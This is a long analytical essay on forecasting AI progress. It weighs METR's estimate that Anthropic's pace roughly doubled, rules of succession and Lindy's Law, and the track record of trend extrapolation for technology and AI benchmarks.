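The last candidate explanation is that AI was speeding up AI research. In an informal poll, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. The company thought this raised the overall pace of progress much less, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. Greenblatt thought a fourfold speedup of the staff would raise the pace by about 1.75 times.

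### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn, Mythos was clearly more than a single outlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to three times the earlier rate.

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

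The main public evidence is again the AECI. Globaia puts the slope at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October.

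Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. The 1.4 figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and partly caught up, but too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

Epoch AI's scores suggest that a large part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. Between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points, while the trend line for the best models from any company rose by 7.6. The other five points or so took Anthropic from behind the frontier to the front. A company can make that gain only once, so Anthropic's lead since then would have to come from something else.

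The trend may also have both jumped and steepened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a sudden rise at Mythos and found that a slope about 1.6 times the old one then fits quite well. On this reading, the jump accounts for some of the apparent acceleration but not all of it. dprkay also notes that the error bars are large, and that people often design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, which might make progress on any index of such benchmarks look like a series of straight lines.

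METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Globaia reports an AI Futures Project calculation that, on that guess, AI alone would make the pace about 1.7 times as fast.

Staff reports are a poor check on that figure. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were claiming to be about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated such answers as very weak evidence. Even if the claims were accurate, the effect on progress would be uncertain, because Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree about how much productivity gains speed it up. Anthropic estimates that a 40-fold gain doubles the pace of progress. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, a 12-fold gain would multiply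 it by 1.6 on Anthropic's estimate and by 2.7 on Greenblatt's.

METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing what is speeding up Anthropic's research could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is contributing to the speedup but finds it hard to say by how much.

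The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Naam argues that benchmarks favour such tasks because a computer can mark them. He also argues that the length of task models could reliably complete in OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A doubling of Anthropic's pace on benchmarks may therefore mean much less than a doubling in usefulness.

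If METR is right about the cause, coding agents may have bent the capability trend at one company, after a delay. METR found that AI was helping mainly as an assistant to human researchers, which is how most programmers use agents. The agents would have raised capability indirectly, by helping people build the next model, whereas in the hockey-stick argument the new way of working makes an existing model more useful.

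Reasoning models offer a simpler explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of posts, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's findings by comparing the companies one by one. The 2024 bend was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once. Nobody credited coding agents with the first bend, because they were not yet good enough, so Anthropic's later bend could also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI's.

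This account fits the overall ECI, which hasn't bent twice, but it fits Anthropic's scores less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI lists as a reasoning model, scored 7.5 points higher in February 2025 than its predecessor had four months earlier, so Anthropic's jump from reasoning seems to have come well before the slope of its scores changed. Anthropic may not have scaled up reinforcement learning until later, but the public record doesn't show when.

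If the speedup is a delayed gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's progress would follow a steeper but straight line, and 2027 would bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. If AI is instead speeding up AI research, the line should keep getting steeper. Globaia cites forecasts of four to five years of progress in 2027 on that assumption. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident that it found them all.

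## What past additions can tell us about the next one

On the strictest count, only one of the ten additions since 2021 brought a clear jump. A forecast of the next addition based on this record can change a lot depending on which cases the forecaster includes and whether the forecaster judges them alike enough to average.

### Forgotten failures

The usual formula for estimating a probability from a short record is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. If something has happened S times in N tries, the rule gives a chance of (S + 1)/(N + 2) that it will happen on the next try. This adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the forecast is never 0% or 100%, even if every try so far has had the same result.

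Suppose companies have released eight additions and two of them brought jumps. The rule gives the next one a 3/10 chance, or 30%, of bringing one too. Someone who has forgotten the six failures counts two jumps in two additions, and the same rule gives 3/4, or 75%.

Some people argue from lists that leave out the failures. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, described progress as going from a simple chatbot to web search, a thinking mode and then agents, and said sceptics should have to explain why the sequence would stop there. That list omits plugins, Auto-GPT and image input. Another commenter said he would be more open-minded if believers regularly compared their forecasts with the many failed technology predictions.

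The historical table gives these results:

| What counts as a jump | Jumps | Additions | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 | 10 | 17% |
| Chat only, leaving out personal agents as too recent | 1 | 9 | 18% |
| Chat and coding agents | 2 | 10 | 25% |
| Chat, coding agents and the image feature of March 2025 | 3 | 11 | 31% |
| Chat and all three delayed rises | 4 | 10 | 42% |
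| Chat and coding agents, with everything else forgotten | 2 | 2 | 75% |

With ten additions, reclassifying one case moves the forecast by 1/12, or about eight percentage points. For example, if live voice did bring a jump in autumn 2024, the forecast in the first row rises from 17% to 25%.

Coding agents are the most important case, and people who wrote about them at the time were less sure there had been a jump than people are now. In December 2025, a month after Opus 4.5 came out, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) called the year's advances in coding agents "more incremental", though huge in total, and said most people couldn't see them. A count of jumps made that month might well have left coding agents out.

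The table probably also overstates how often additions succeed, since it includes only those that somebody remembered. AI companies release new features all the time, and nobody keeps a list of the ones that people ignored. Adding five forgotten failures to the table would lower the chance from 25% to 18%.

The rule also starts high, giving a chance of (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%, before any tries. In a report for Open Philanthropy on when AI might match human abilities, Tom Davidson called this the main problem with using the rule for such forecasts, because 50% is implausibly high for a first attempt. It seems too high for a new AI product as well. To start at 10% instead, a forecaster can add one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures, rather than one of each. The estimate is then 10% if only chat counts and 15% if coding agents do too.

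### Counting years instead of additions

The rule also needs a definition of a "try", and the choice is often arbitrary. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single try and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other treats the same decade as ten one-year tries and gets 11/21, or 52%.

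Sevilla and Erdil solve this problem by treating time as continuous. If S events have occurred in a fixed period of T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). The historical table covers about five and a half years, from June 2021 to December 2026. The chance of at least one jump in the next year is 28% if only chat counts as a past jump, and 39% if coding agents count too.

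Counting additions instead of years gives figures fairly close to these. Companies have released nearly two additions a year, and Laplace's rule gives a 29% chance of at least one jump in the next two additions if only chat counts as a jump, or 42% if coding agents do too. It matters more that people state which they mean, because "a 25% chance for the next addition" and "a 25% chance next year" are different forecasts.

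### Why the ten cases are not repeats

Even if every addition had the same chance of bringing a jump, like tosses of the same bent coin, ten additions would tell us little about that chance. If one of the ten brought a jump, Laplace's assumptions give a 90% probability that the chance is between 3% and 36%. If two did, the range is 8% to 47%.

The ten additions are even less informative than ten tosses, because the chance that an addition succeeds can hardly be constant while language models keep changing. The different fates of Auto-GPT and Claude Code suggest as much. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a forecasting model that treats calendar years like tosses, each with the same unknown chance of producing human-level AI.

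Later additions also built on earlier ones. For example, coding agents built on trained reasoning. We could treat everything that lets a model act (plugins, self-prompting agents, computer use, coding agents and personal agents) as five attempts at one idea. That leaves six ideas and two jumps, so the rule gives 3/8, or 38%. But that is the chance that the next entirely new idea brings a jump, and a better kind of agent wouldn't count as one.

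It's hard to tell whether the odds that a new addition will bring a jump are rising or falling. Better models should raise them, since each new interface has more ability to draw on. But one of the five additions released by the end of 2023 brought a jump, and at most one of the five since then has. The later ones have had less time to show results, so this is only weak evidence against rising odds.

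Some successes also can't happen again on the same scale. ChatGPT could gain users so quickly in 2022 because hardly anyone had used a language model. It now has 1.2 billion weekly users, so a tenfold increase would require more people than there are on Earth. Another jump would have to be in time saved or money earned.

Research successes can also stop coming. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, gives the American space programme as an example. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958, then fourfold in the next four. Someone extending that trend would have expected bases on the Moon and astronauts on Mars, but the share halved within about five more years and never recovered. Carlini raises the possibility that reinforcement learning was a one-off trick, or that each new trick will be harder to find than the last. He also admits that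 he badly underestimated language models between 2018 and 2021, which is part of his case for wide margins of error in both directions.

### Lindy's Law

A different method uses only the time since the last advance, not success rates. Alexander used it in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who think that language models can never match human intelligence and that the danger is therefore far off. He argues that even if AI needs another breakthrough as big as the language model, that breakthrough might come soon.

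His tool is Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. If the last advance came T years ago, the chance of another within the next t years is

t / (T + t).

Alexander dates the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to 2017, so T is nine. The chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so T is 16, and the chance of an advance as important as that one reaches 25% after a little over five years.

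The formula assumes that we aren't looking at a special moment. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander imagines walking past a geyser with a sign that gives the time since its last eruption. If the sign gives 100,000 years, an eruption in the next hour would be an amazing coincidence, but if it gives ten minutes, one is quite likely. Suppose we arrive T years after the last eruption, and our visit is equally likely to fall at any point between two eruptions. The next eruption comes within t years only if we are already more than T/(T + t) of the way through the interval, and the chance of that is 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

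Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, finds a flaw in this derivation. He was criticising J. Richard Gott, a physicist who used the same formula to predict how long things would survive, from Broadway plays to the human race. The geyser argument works for a visitor who can't see the sign. Once we know T, the forecast depends on what we already believed about how long such intervals last. To get Gott's formula, we must already believe that the probability of an interval of length L is proportional to 1/L², which means we have no idea what length is typical.

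Caves tested the point with pet dogs. Gott's formula gives any dog an even chance of living to twice its present age. For each of six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would die before reaching twice its age. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

We have some evidence about the timing of AI breakthroughs. The gaps between the advances on Alexander's list, which runs from 1967 to 2024, are 43, seven, five and two years. This suggests that advances are coming faster, or perhaps that people remember more of the recent ones. Alexander presents Lindy's Law as a default for "true ignorance" and would prefer an explicit model. He also expects the next advance sooner than the law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly.

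Another problem is that the law has more than one meaning. In Alexander's formula, the median wait is nine years, but the average is infinite because a few waits are extremely long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), an astronomy paper about how long signs of alien technology might last, uses a version in which the average remaining life is proportional to present age. If the average remaining wait equals the time already passed, T, the chance of an advance within t years becomes 1 − (T/(T + t))². For T = 9 and t = 3, that is 44%, compared with 25% under Alexander's formula.

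The answer depends even more on which past event starts the clock. The table uses Alexander's formula and his dates, with coding agents added.

| Last event that counts | Years since then | Chance of another within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 6% | 16% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 10% | 25% |
| Chatbots (2022) | 4 | 20% | 43% |
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 33% | 60% |
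| Coding agents (late 2025) | 1 | 50% | 75% |

The forecast here depends almost entirely on how we define the thing whose age we are measuring. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* calls asking for that definition a shallow criticism, since a forecaster can fix the problem by being more precise. The rows also cover events of different sizes. The transformer row gives the chance of another invention on the scale of the transformer, and a new way of using language models could be far smaller. Alexander's 25% therefore can't serve as a forecast of the next interaction modality.

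An estimate based on several past events depends less on any one date. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of a major earthquake in Chile over seven and a half years. They got 52% from the date of the latest earthquake, 62% from the last three and 56% from the last 14. AI forecasters have far fewer than 14 comparable events.

Alexander applies the same law to the overall trend in AI capabilities. He dates the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives a 2/9 chance, or 22%, that it ends within two years. He is answering people who expect progress to level off, but the law covers any change in a trend's shape, including an upward bend. The trend already steepened in 2024, and if we date it from then, it is two years old and the chance of another change within two years is 50%.

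Alexander also argues that a new approach would quickly become useful. He says companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the computing power. The long wait between Auto-GPT and reliable coding agents suggests otherwise, and spending more on an existing idea doesn't always shorten such a wait.

### Counting the same jump twice

Suppose an index of AI capability rose 30 points in three years, and 12 of those points came from two jumps of six points each. A forecaster fits a straight line and gets ten points a year. She expects another jump next year, so she adds six and forecasts a rise of 16 points.

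She has counted jumps twice, because the trend of ten points a year already includes them. Without the jumps, the index rose by 18 points in three years, or six a year. If a jump of the usual six points is certain next year, the right forecast is 6 + 6 = 12. If jumps continue at the old rate of two every three years, the average forecast is 6 + (2/3 × 6) = 10, the same as the trend. A forecast of 16 makes sense only if she expects a jump of ten points, much bigger than either of the earlier ones.

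Extending the trend line assumes that jumps will keep coming, so someone who thinks jumps are rare would expect less progress than the trend. If the chance of a jump next year is only 25%, the same arithmetic gives an average forecast of 6 + (0.25 × 6) = 7.5 points, which is below the trend.

A forecast that adds a jump to a trend counts jumps twice if the period used to fit the trend already includes them. The ECI line for reasoning models contains no obvious jump, so adding one would be legitimate. A 25% chance of another 4.7-point jump, like the one at o1, raises the average forecast from 14 points a year to about 15.

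Forecasters can make the mistake without mentioning a jump. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* suggests that METR's 80% time horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. If so, anyone who extends the trend from the fast period assumes that a one-off gain will happen again every year.

### Would a new approach continue the old line?

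*New Paradigms Won't Save You* also makes a stronger claim than its 25% figure. Alexander thinks the best forecast is to extend the current trend even if language models eventually stop improving, because a new approach would most likely begin where they leave off, "going at the same rate".

His reasons are partly commercial. As long as larger language models keep getting better, AI companies have little reason to risk money on something else. If the gains stop, they will spend a few confused months trying the alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and progress will resume once one works. The airspeed record rose in roughly this way, as engineers replaced propellers with turbojets and later with ramjets. But it stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

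If Alexander is right, a new way of using models is no reason to raise a forecast. The strongest evidence against him is the acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts progress at about eight ECI points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Someone who extended the old rate for two years from that April would have predicted a gain of 16 points, but the new rate gives 30. The 14-point difference is almost two years of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the old rate is very uncertain too.

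Events in 2024 fit half of Alexander's account. A new method arrived as the old one seemed to be slowing, but progress then became about twice as fast instead of continuing at the same rate. Carlini recalls people saying, just before reinforcement learning produced o1, that language models had reached a plateau and nothing would beat GPT-4. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, he thought it was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark.

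Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR estimates at about two times, is a second exception. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speedup, and that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The estimate could be too high, because METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae reports.

Trends do sometimes bend upward, so a forecast that allows for no change in slope is too confident. But the two bends are weak evidence for raising every forecast, because neither came directly from a new interaction modality. A forecaster in early 2024 who expected the next interface to speed up progress would have been right that progress would speed up but wrong about why.

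### A probability and a range

The past additions allow a rough forecast of whether a jump will come next year. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 28% or 39% chance, depending on whether coding agents count. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the formula starts with an imaginary success and the record omits forgotten failures. A chance between 15% and 40% seems reasonable.

The size of a jump is also uncertain. The jump in capability at o1 equaled about nine months of earlier progress, and the jump in Anthropic's revenue equaled two to eight months, depending on the baseline. A jump next year might therefore bring progress forward by two to nine months. Multiplying by the chance of a jump gives an average gain of between a week or two and about three and a half months. A larger jump is possible, but these two cases give no reason to expect one.

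The record is least helpful about timing. If we count two past jumps, the formula gives a 50% chance of another by about May 2028, but the range is wide, with a 25% chance that it comes before July 2027 and a 25% chance that it comes after early 2030. If we count only chat, the formula gives a 50% chance of another jump by the spring of 2029 and a 25% chance that it comes after the middle of 2032.

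## How well extrapolation has forecast technology and AI

Ten additions are far too few to test a forecasting method. Other technologies have longer records, which researchers have used to measure how far off trend forecasts usually are and whether expecting jumps would have improved them. AI forecasts have a much shorter history, but a few included dates and numbers that we can now check.

### Costs that keep falling

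Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they forecast costs from past dates, using only the six years of data before each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

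Their model is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average change per year, and n_t is that year's random surprise. The model and an ordinary trend line give different forecasts after a surprise. Suppose an index of AI capability has been gaining ten points a year and should reach 110 this year, but a new method takes it to 116. Someone who follows the old trend line treats the extra six points as a fluke and forecasts 120 for next year. In a random walk the six points stay, so the forecast is 126. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

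They estimated μ by dividing the total change over the recent past by the number of years, so the rate already includes any jump in that period.

The model also predicts how quickly forecasts get worse. If a forecaster uses m yearly changes to look τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of a typical year's squared surprise, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term grows because surprises accumulate. The τ²/m term grows because the forecaster has slightly misjudged the rate, and the resulting error increases every year. Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's surprise.

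| History used | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yearly changes | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 16 yearly changes | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

The real errors grew with time in this way but were about 40% larger, because a surprise in one year tended to carry over into the next. The forecasts kept improving with more years of history, up to 16, the most the data could test. AI forecasters who fit trends only to the period since progress sped up in 2024 have two or three years of data, which is too little even for the table's top row.

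Trends sometimes broke, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. At horizons beyond about a decade, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond expected this to continue. Even so, they gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Their results probably make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it had improved, which nobody could have done at the start. The 13 technologies they dropped included nuclear power, whose cost rose. People who extend trends in AI benchmarks also choose their measures after seeing which ones went up.

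Extra information doesn't necessarily improve technology forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers had made. The production figures improved accuracy only slightly. When one method overestimated a technology's progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

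In Farmer and Lafond's data, a typical surprise for a fast-improving technology was worth roughly nine months of ordinary progress. For solar panels it was about a year and a half. The jump in capability when reasoning models arrived was also worth about nine months, so a year with a jump of that size would have been unremarkable for many of these technologies.

### Steps and waits

Other studies give more support to the expectation of jumps. Sood and Tellis found that technologies tend to go through many periods of no improvement, followed by spurts. For example, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again, which a forecast extending the flat part of the curve would have missed.

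Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. One part predicts the wait until the next improvement, and the other predicts its size. Both use the technology's own past steps and those of other technologies. The forecast stays flat between steps.

They tested the model on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and computer memory. They held back the last five years of data and compared the model's forecasts with those of several other models. The simplest predicted no change. Another was an exponential curve, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two.

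| Forecasting method | Median error on a logarithmic scale | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | Wrong by 22% |
| No change | 0.24 | Wrong by 27% |
| Exponential curve | 0.45 | Wrong by 57% |

These figures come from forecasts made without extra information, such as the number of competing technologies. Adding that information reduced the error of Step And Wait to 0.13 and that of the exponential curve to 0.30.

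Exponential growth forecast worse than predicting no change at all, but some of these technologies rarely improved. Incandescent bulbs improved about once every 20 years, so "no change" was a safe forecast for any five-year period. Farmer and Lafond had excluded technologies without clear progress. They also estimated each rate from recent years, whereas Sood and colleagues fitted their exponential curves to all the data before the hidden period, which for some technologies covered more than a century.

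Sood and colleagues also defined a step very broadly, as any improvement in the best product on sale, however small. Magnetic storage improved by an average of about 42% every 15 months, or 0.28 a year on their logarithmic scale. A smooth exponential curve fitted to the same technology rises by 0.31 a year, so the steps and the curve would be hard to tell apart over a decade.

The same is true of language models. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the average wait for a new ECI record was less than two months. When records come that often, a forecaster looking a year ahead loses little accuracy by extrapolating in a straight line.

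The choice between Step And Wait and an exponential curve matters more for other technologies, such as fibre-optic cable, which became roughly nine times faster about every two years. Its estimated long-run growth rate was more than twice as high under Step And Wait as under the exponential curve. Sood and colleagues also found that newer technologies tended to take larger steps after shorter waits, which gives some support to the expectation that AI will keep surprising people.

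Still, Step And Wait is a form of extrapolation. It assumes that future steps will resemble past ones in size and timing, so it gives no reason to expect the next one to be unusually large. It also contradicts Farmer and Lafond less than it seems to, because Sood and colleagues mainly object to using one famous rate for every technology, and Farmer and Lafond let each technology have its own rate.

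### How rare very large jumps are

AI Impacts searched for much larger jumps. Early on, it had verified only around five worth more than ten years of progress, and it described the base rate for all technologies as extremely low. Its survey eventually covered 38 trends and found ten jumps that clearly exceeded a hundred years of progress. It estimated that jumps of this size happened about once per thousand years in each trend.

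Even that rate is probably too high for an ordinary technology. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because people had suggested them as likely places to find a jump, so its sample probably overrepresents jumps.

The survey is good evidence against an enormous jump but little evidence either way about a smaller one. Sood and colleagues would count a jump worth nine months of progress as a step, Farmer and Lafond would treat it as a forecast error of ordinary size, and AI Impacts would leave it out as far too small. These differences explain most of the apparent conflict between the studies. Technologies often improve unevenly from year to year, the unevenness partly averages out over longer periods, and enormous jumps are rare.

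A sensible forecast for next year adds the technology's average yearly gain to its current level. If AI were as erratic as the fast-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, this forecast could easily be wrong by a year's progress in either direction. The ECI has been much steadier than those technologies since reasoning models appeared.

### Predicted scores and actual scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) came closest to pure extrapolation in AI. It used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. The best models' ratings had risen almost in a straight line over time, so the paper extended that line. It then used an S-shaped curve to convert each predicted rating into a benchmark score, since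 no score can go above 100%.

They chose this method after testing six methods on 38 existing models. Predicting scores directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting the Elo rating from the release date, and then scores from the rating, reduced the error to 9.5 points. Using a measure built from other benchmarks instead of Elo gave a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but many of the leading models lacked the scores needed to calculate it. Some of these tests covered forecasts only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence of accuracy over a year or more.

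The paper's main forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that a model must fix. The forecast had two versions because scores depended heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in a simple agent with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, while the best public agent using the same model solved 62%.

Epoch AI based its early 2025 forecast on computing power. Most leading models since GPT-4 had used a similar amount of training compute, and the next generation would use about ten times more. Epoch AI assumed that better algorithms had been doubling the value of each unit of compute every five months. A tenfold increase in compute is about 3.3 doublings, or 17 months of such progress. Adding the progress expected over the ten months left in 2025 gave 27 months of progress in ten months, so Epoch AI expected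 progress to speed up markedly.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, relied on people's judgement instead. In 2022 it asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of forecasting other questions) when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
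|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified with the best agents, January 2026 | Pimpale and colleagues | 87% | About 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent, January 2026 | Pimpale and colleagues | 54% | About 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 90% | About 81% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 75% | About 40% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | Experts, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
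| Mathematical Olympiad gold | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 |

Anthropic reported the 81% figure for its model Claude Opus 4.5. The same model scored 74% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, where every model runs in the same minimal agent. OpenAI reported the result for GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low, because they had mostly studied models from before models were trained to reason. Their forecast for the best agents was six points too high, within the error they had found in testing. Their forecast for a simple agent was 20 points too low. Elaborate software around the model added 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score but only about seven to Opus 4.5's. The agents weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but newer models seem to need less help from the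 software around them. If so, a new agent design would add less to a benchmark score than it once did.

Faults in the benchmark may also have held scores down. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a forecast of 90% may have been higher than a model could legitimately score. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would have pushed scores up.

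Epoch AI was much too optimistic about FrontierMath in 2025, but models caught up with its forecast less than a year later. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest section.

The acceleration Epoch AI expected is harder to judge. The best ECI scores rose about twice as fast in 2025 as they had before reasoning models, but they followed the trend that began in late 2024. Larger models alone don't seem to explain the pace, since GPT-4.5, the sort of scaled-up model Epoch AI had in mind, didn't impress Carlini much. Epoch AI also expected companies to use up to a hundred times more compute for reinforcement learning on reasoning, and that part of its argument has held up better.

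The forecasts based on judgement in 2022 were too pessimistic by five and ten years, and forecasters may still be too pessimistic. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Specialists who follow the trends closely can make the opposite mistake, as Epoch AI did, so we can't correct for expert caution by making every forecast more optimistic.

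### Forecasts of a slowdown

Two other forecasts predicted that progress would fall short of the trend. Both relied on an argument about how language models learn.

In March 2025, one pessimist predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable at particular kinds of task, but that the gains would not spread far beyond work a computer can easily check. The pessimist also expected each generation of agents to manage only slightly longer tasks, with each extension needing steeply rising amounts of compute. No known method would lead to general human-level AI, which probably would not arrive until the 2030s. Several readers gave this overall picture a 60% to 80% probability.

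The prediction about checkable work has done fairly well. In METR's November 2026 tests, models were still weaker at work that calls for judgement, and WeirdML scores did not start rising faster when reasoning models arrived. The prediction about longer tasks has done badly, since time horizons kept doubling every few months and programmers now hand agents varied work in their own projects. The part about human-level AI can't be judged yet because the 2030s haven't begun.

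A more precise forecast from early 2026 was that growth in METR's time horizon would begin to slow that year and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. The time horizon had doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, compared with seven months over the longer record. The forecaster thought this faster pace was temporary because companies could not keep raising reinforcement learning's share of training compute so quickly.

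Models would have kept the earlier gains after the slowdown. Two years at the faster rate bring nearly seven doublings, compared with between three and four at the slower rate, so time horizons would still have been about ten times longer than if the fast period had never happened.

There was no clear sign of a slowdown by late 2026. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours and an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more. A threefold increase would take 11 months at a seven-month doubling time, but Anthropic announced Mythos less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. This compares only two models, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used then. But later estimates still put the doubling time at about four months, and METR's harder tests in November showed some capabilities improving exponentially.

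The forecaster may still be right about 2027, because the limit on reinforcement learning is real. But even with a sound reason to expect a trend to end, it is hard to predict the year, and until the trend ends, simple extrapolation remains more accurate.

### Predicting revenue is a different problem

In the same article, Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI would earn about $12 billion in 2025, including $4.5 billion in the last quarter, equivalent to $18 billion a year. Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports a slightly higher run rate. The forecast was good, but it was also in line with OpenAI's own, so much of its accuracy may have come from the company's plan.

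Epoch AI's more original claim was that improvements in "agency" (the ability to carry out a task over many steps) and in coherence over long stretches of work would raise revenue more than better mathematics or question answering would. Benchmarks focused less on agency and coherence, though. Epoch AI's claim looks right, because Claude Code quickly began to earn money and Anthropic's revenue surged once the agent became more reliable.

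But Epoch AI also expected agents to remain unimpressive at the end of 2025, able to book a restaurant table but not to diagnose and fix a broken internet connection on a user's virtual machine. It thought two more years of progress would probably not bring real agency within reach. It cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle most with abilities that evolved early in animals. Agents became good enough for Willison's programming work within nine months, but Naam's figures on real tasks at Google and OpenAI suggest that the caution was more justified for work in general.

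Epoch AI overestimated models' scores on both benchmarks for which it gave numbers, but underestimated how soon programmers would come to depend on agents. Forecasters therefore can't judge how useful a product will be by simply predicting a test score and converting it into time or money.

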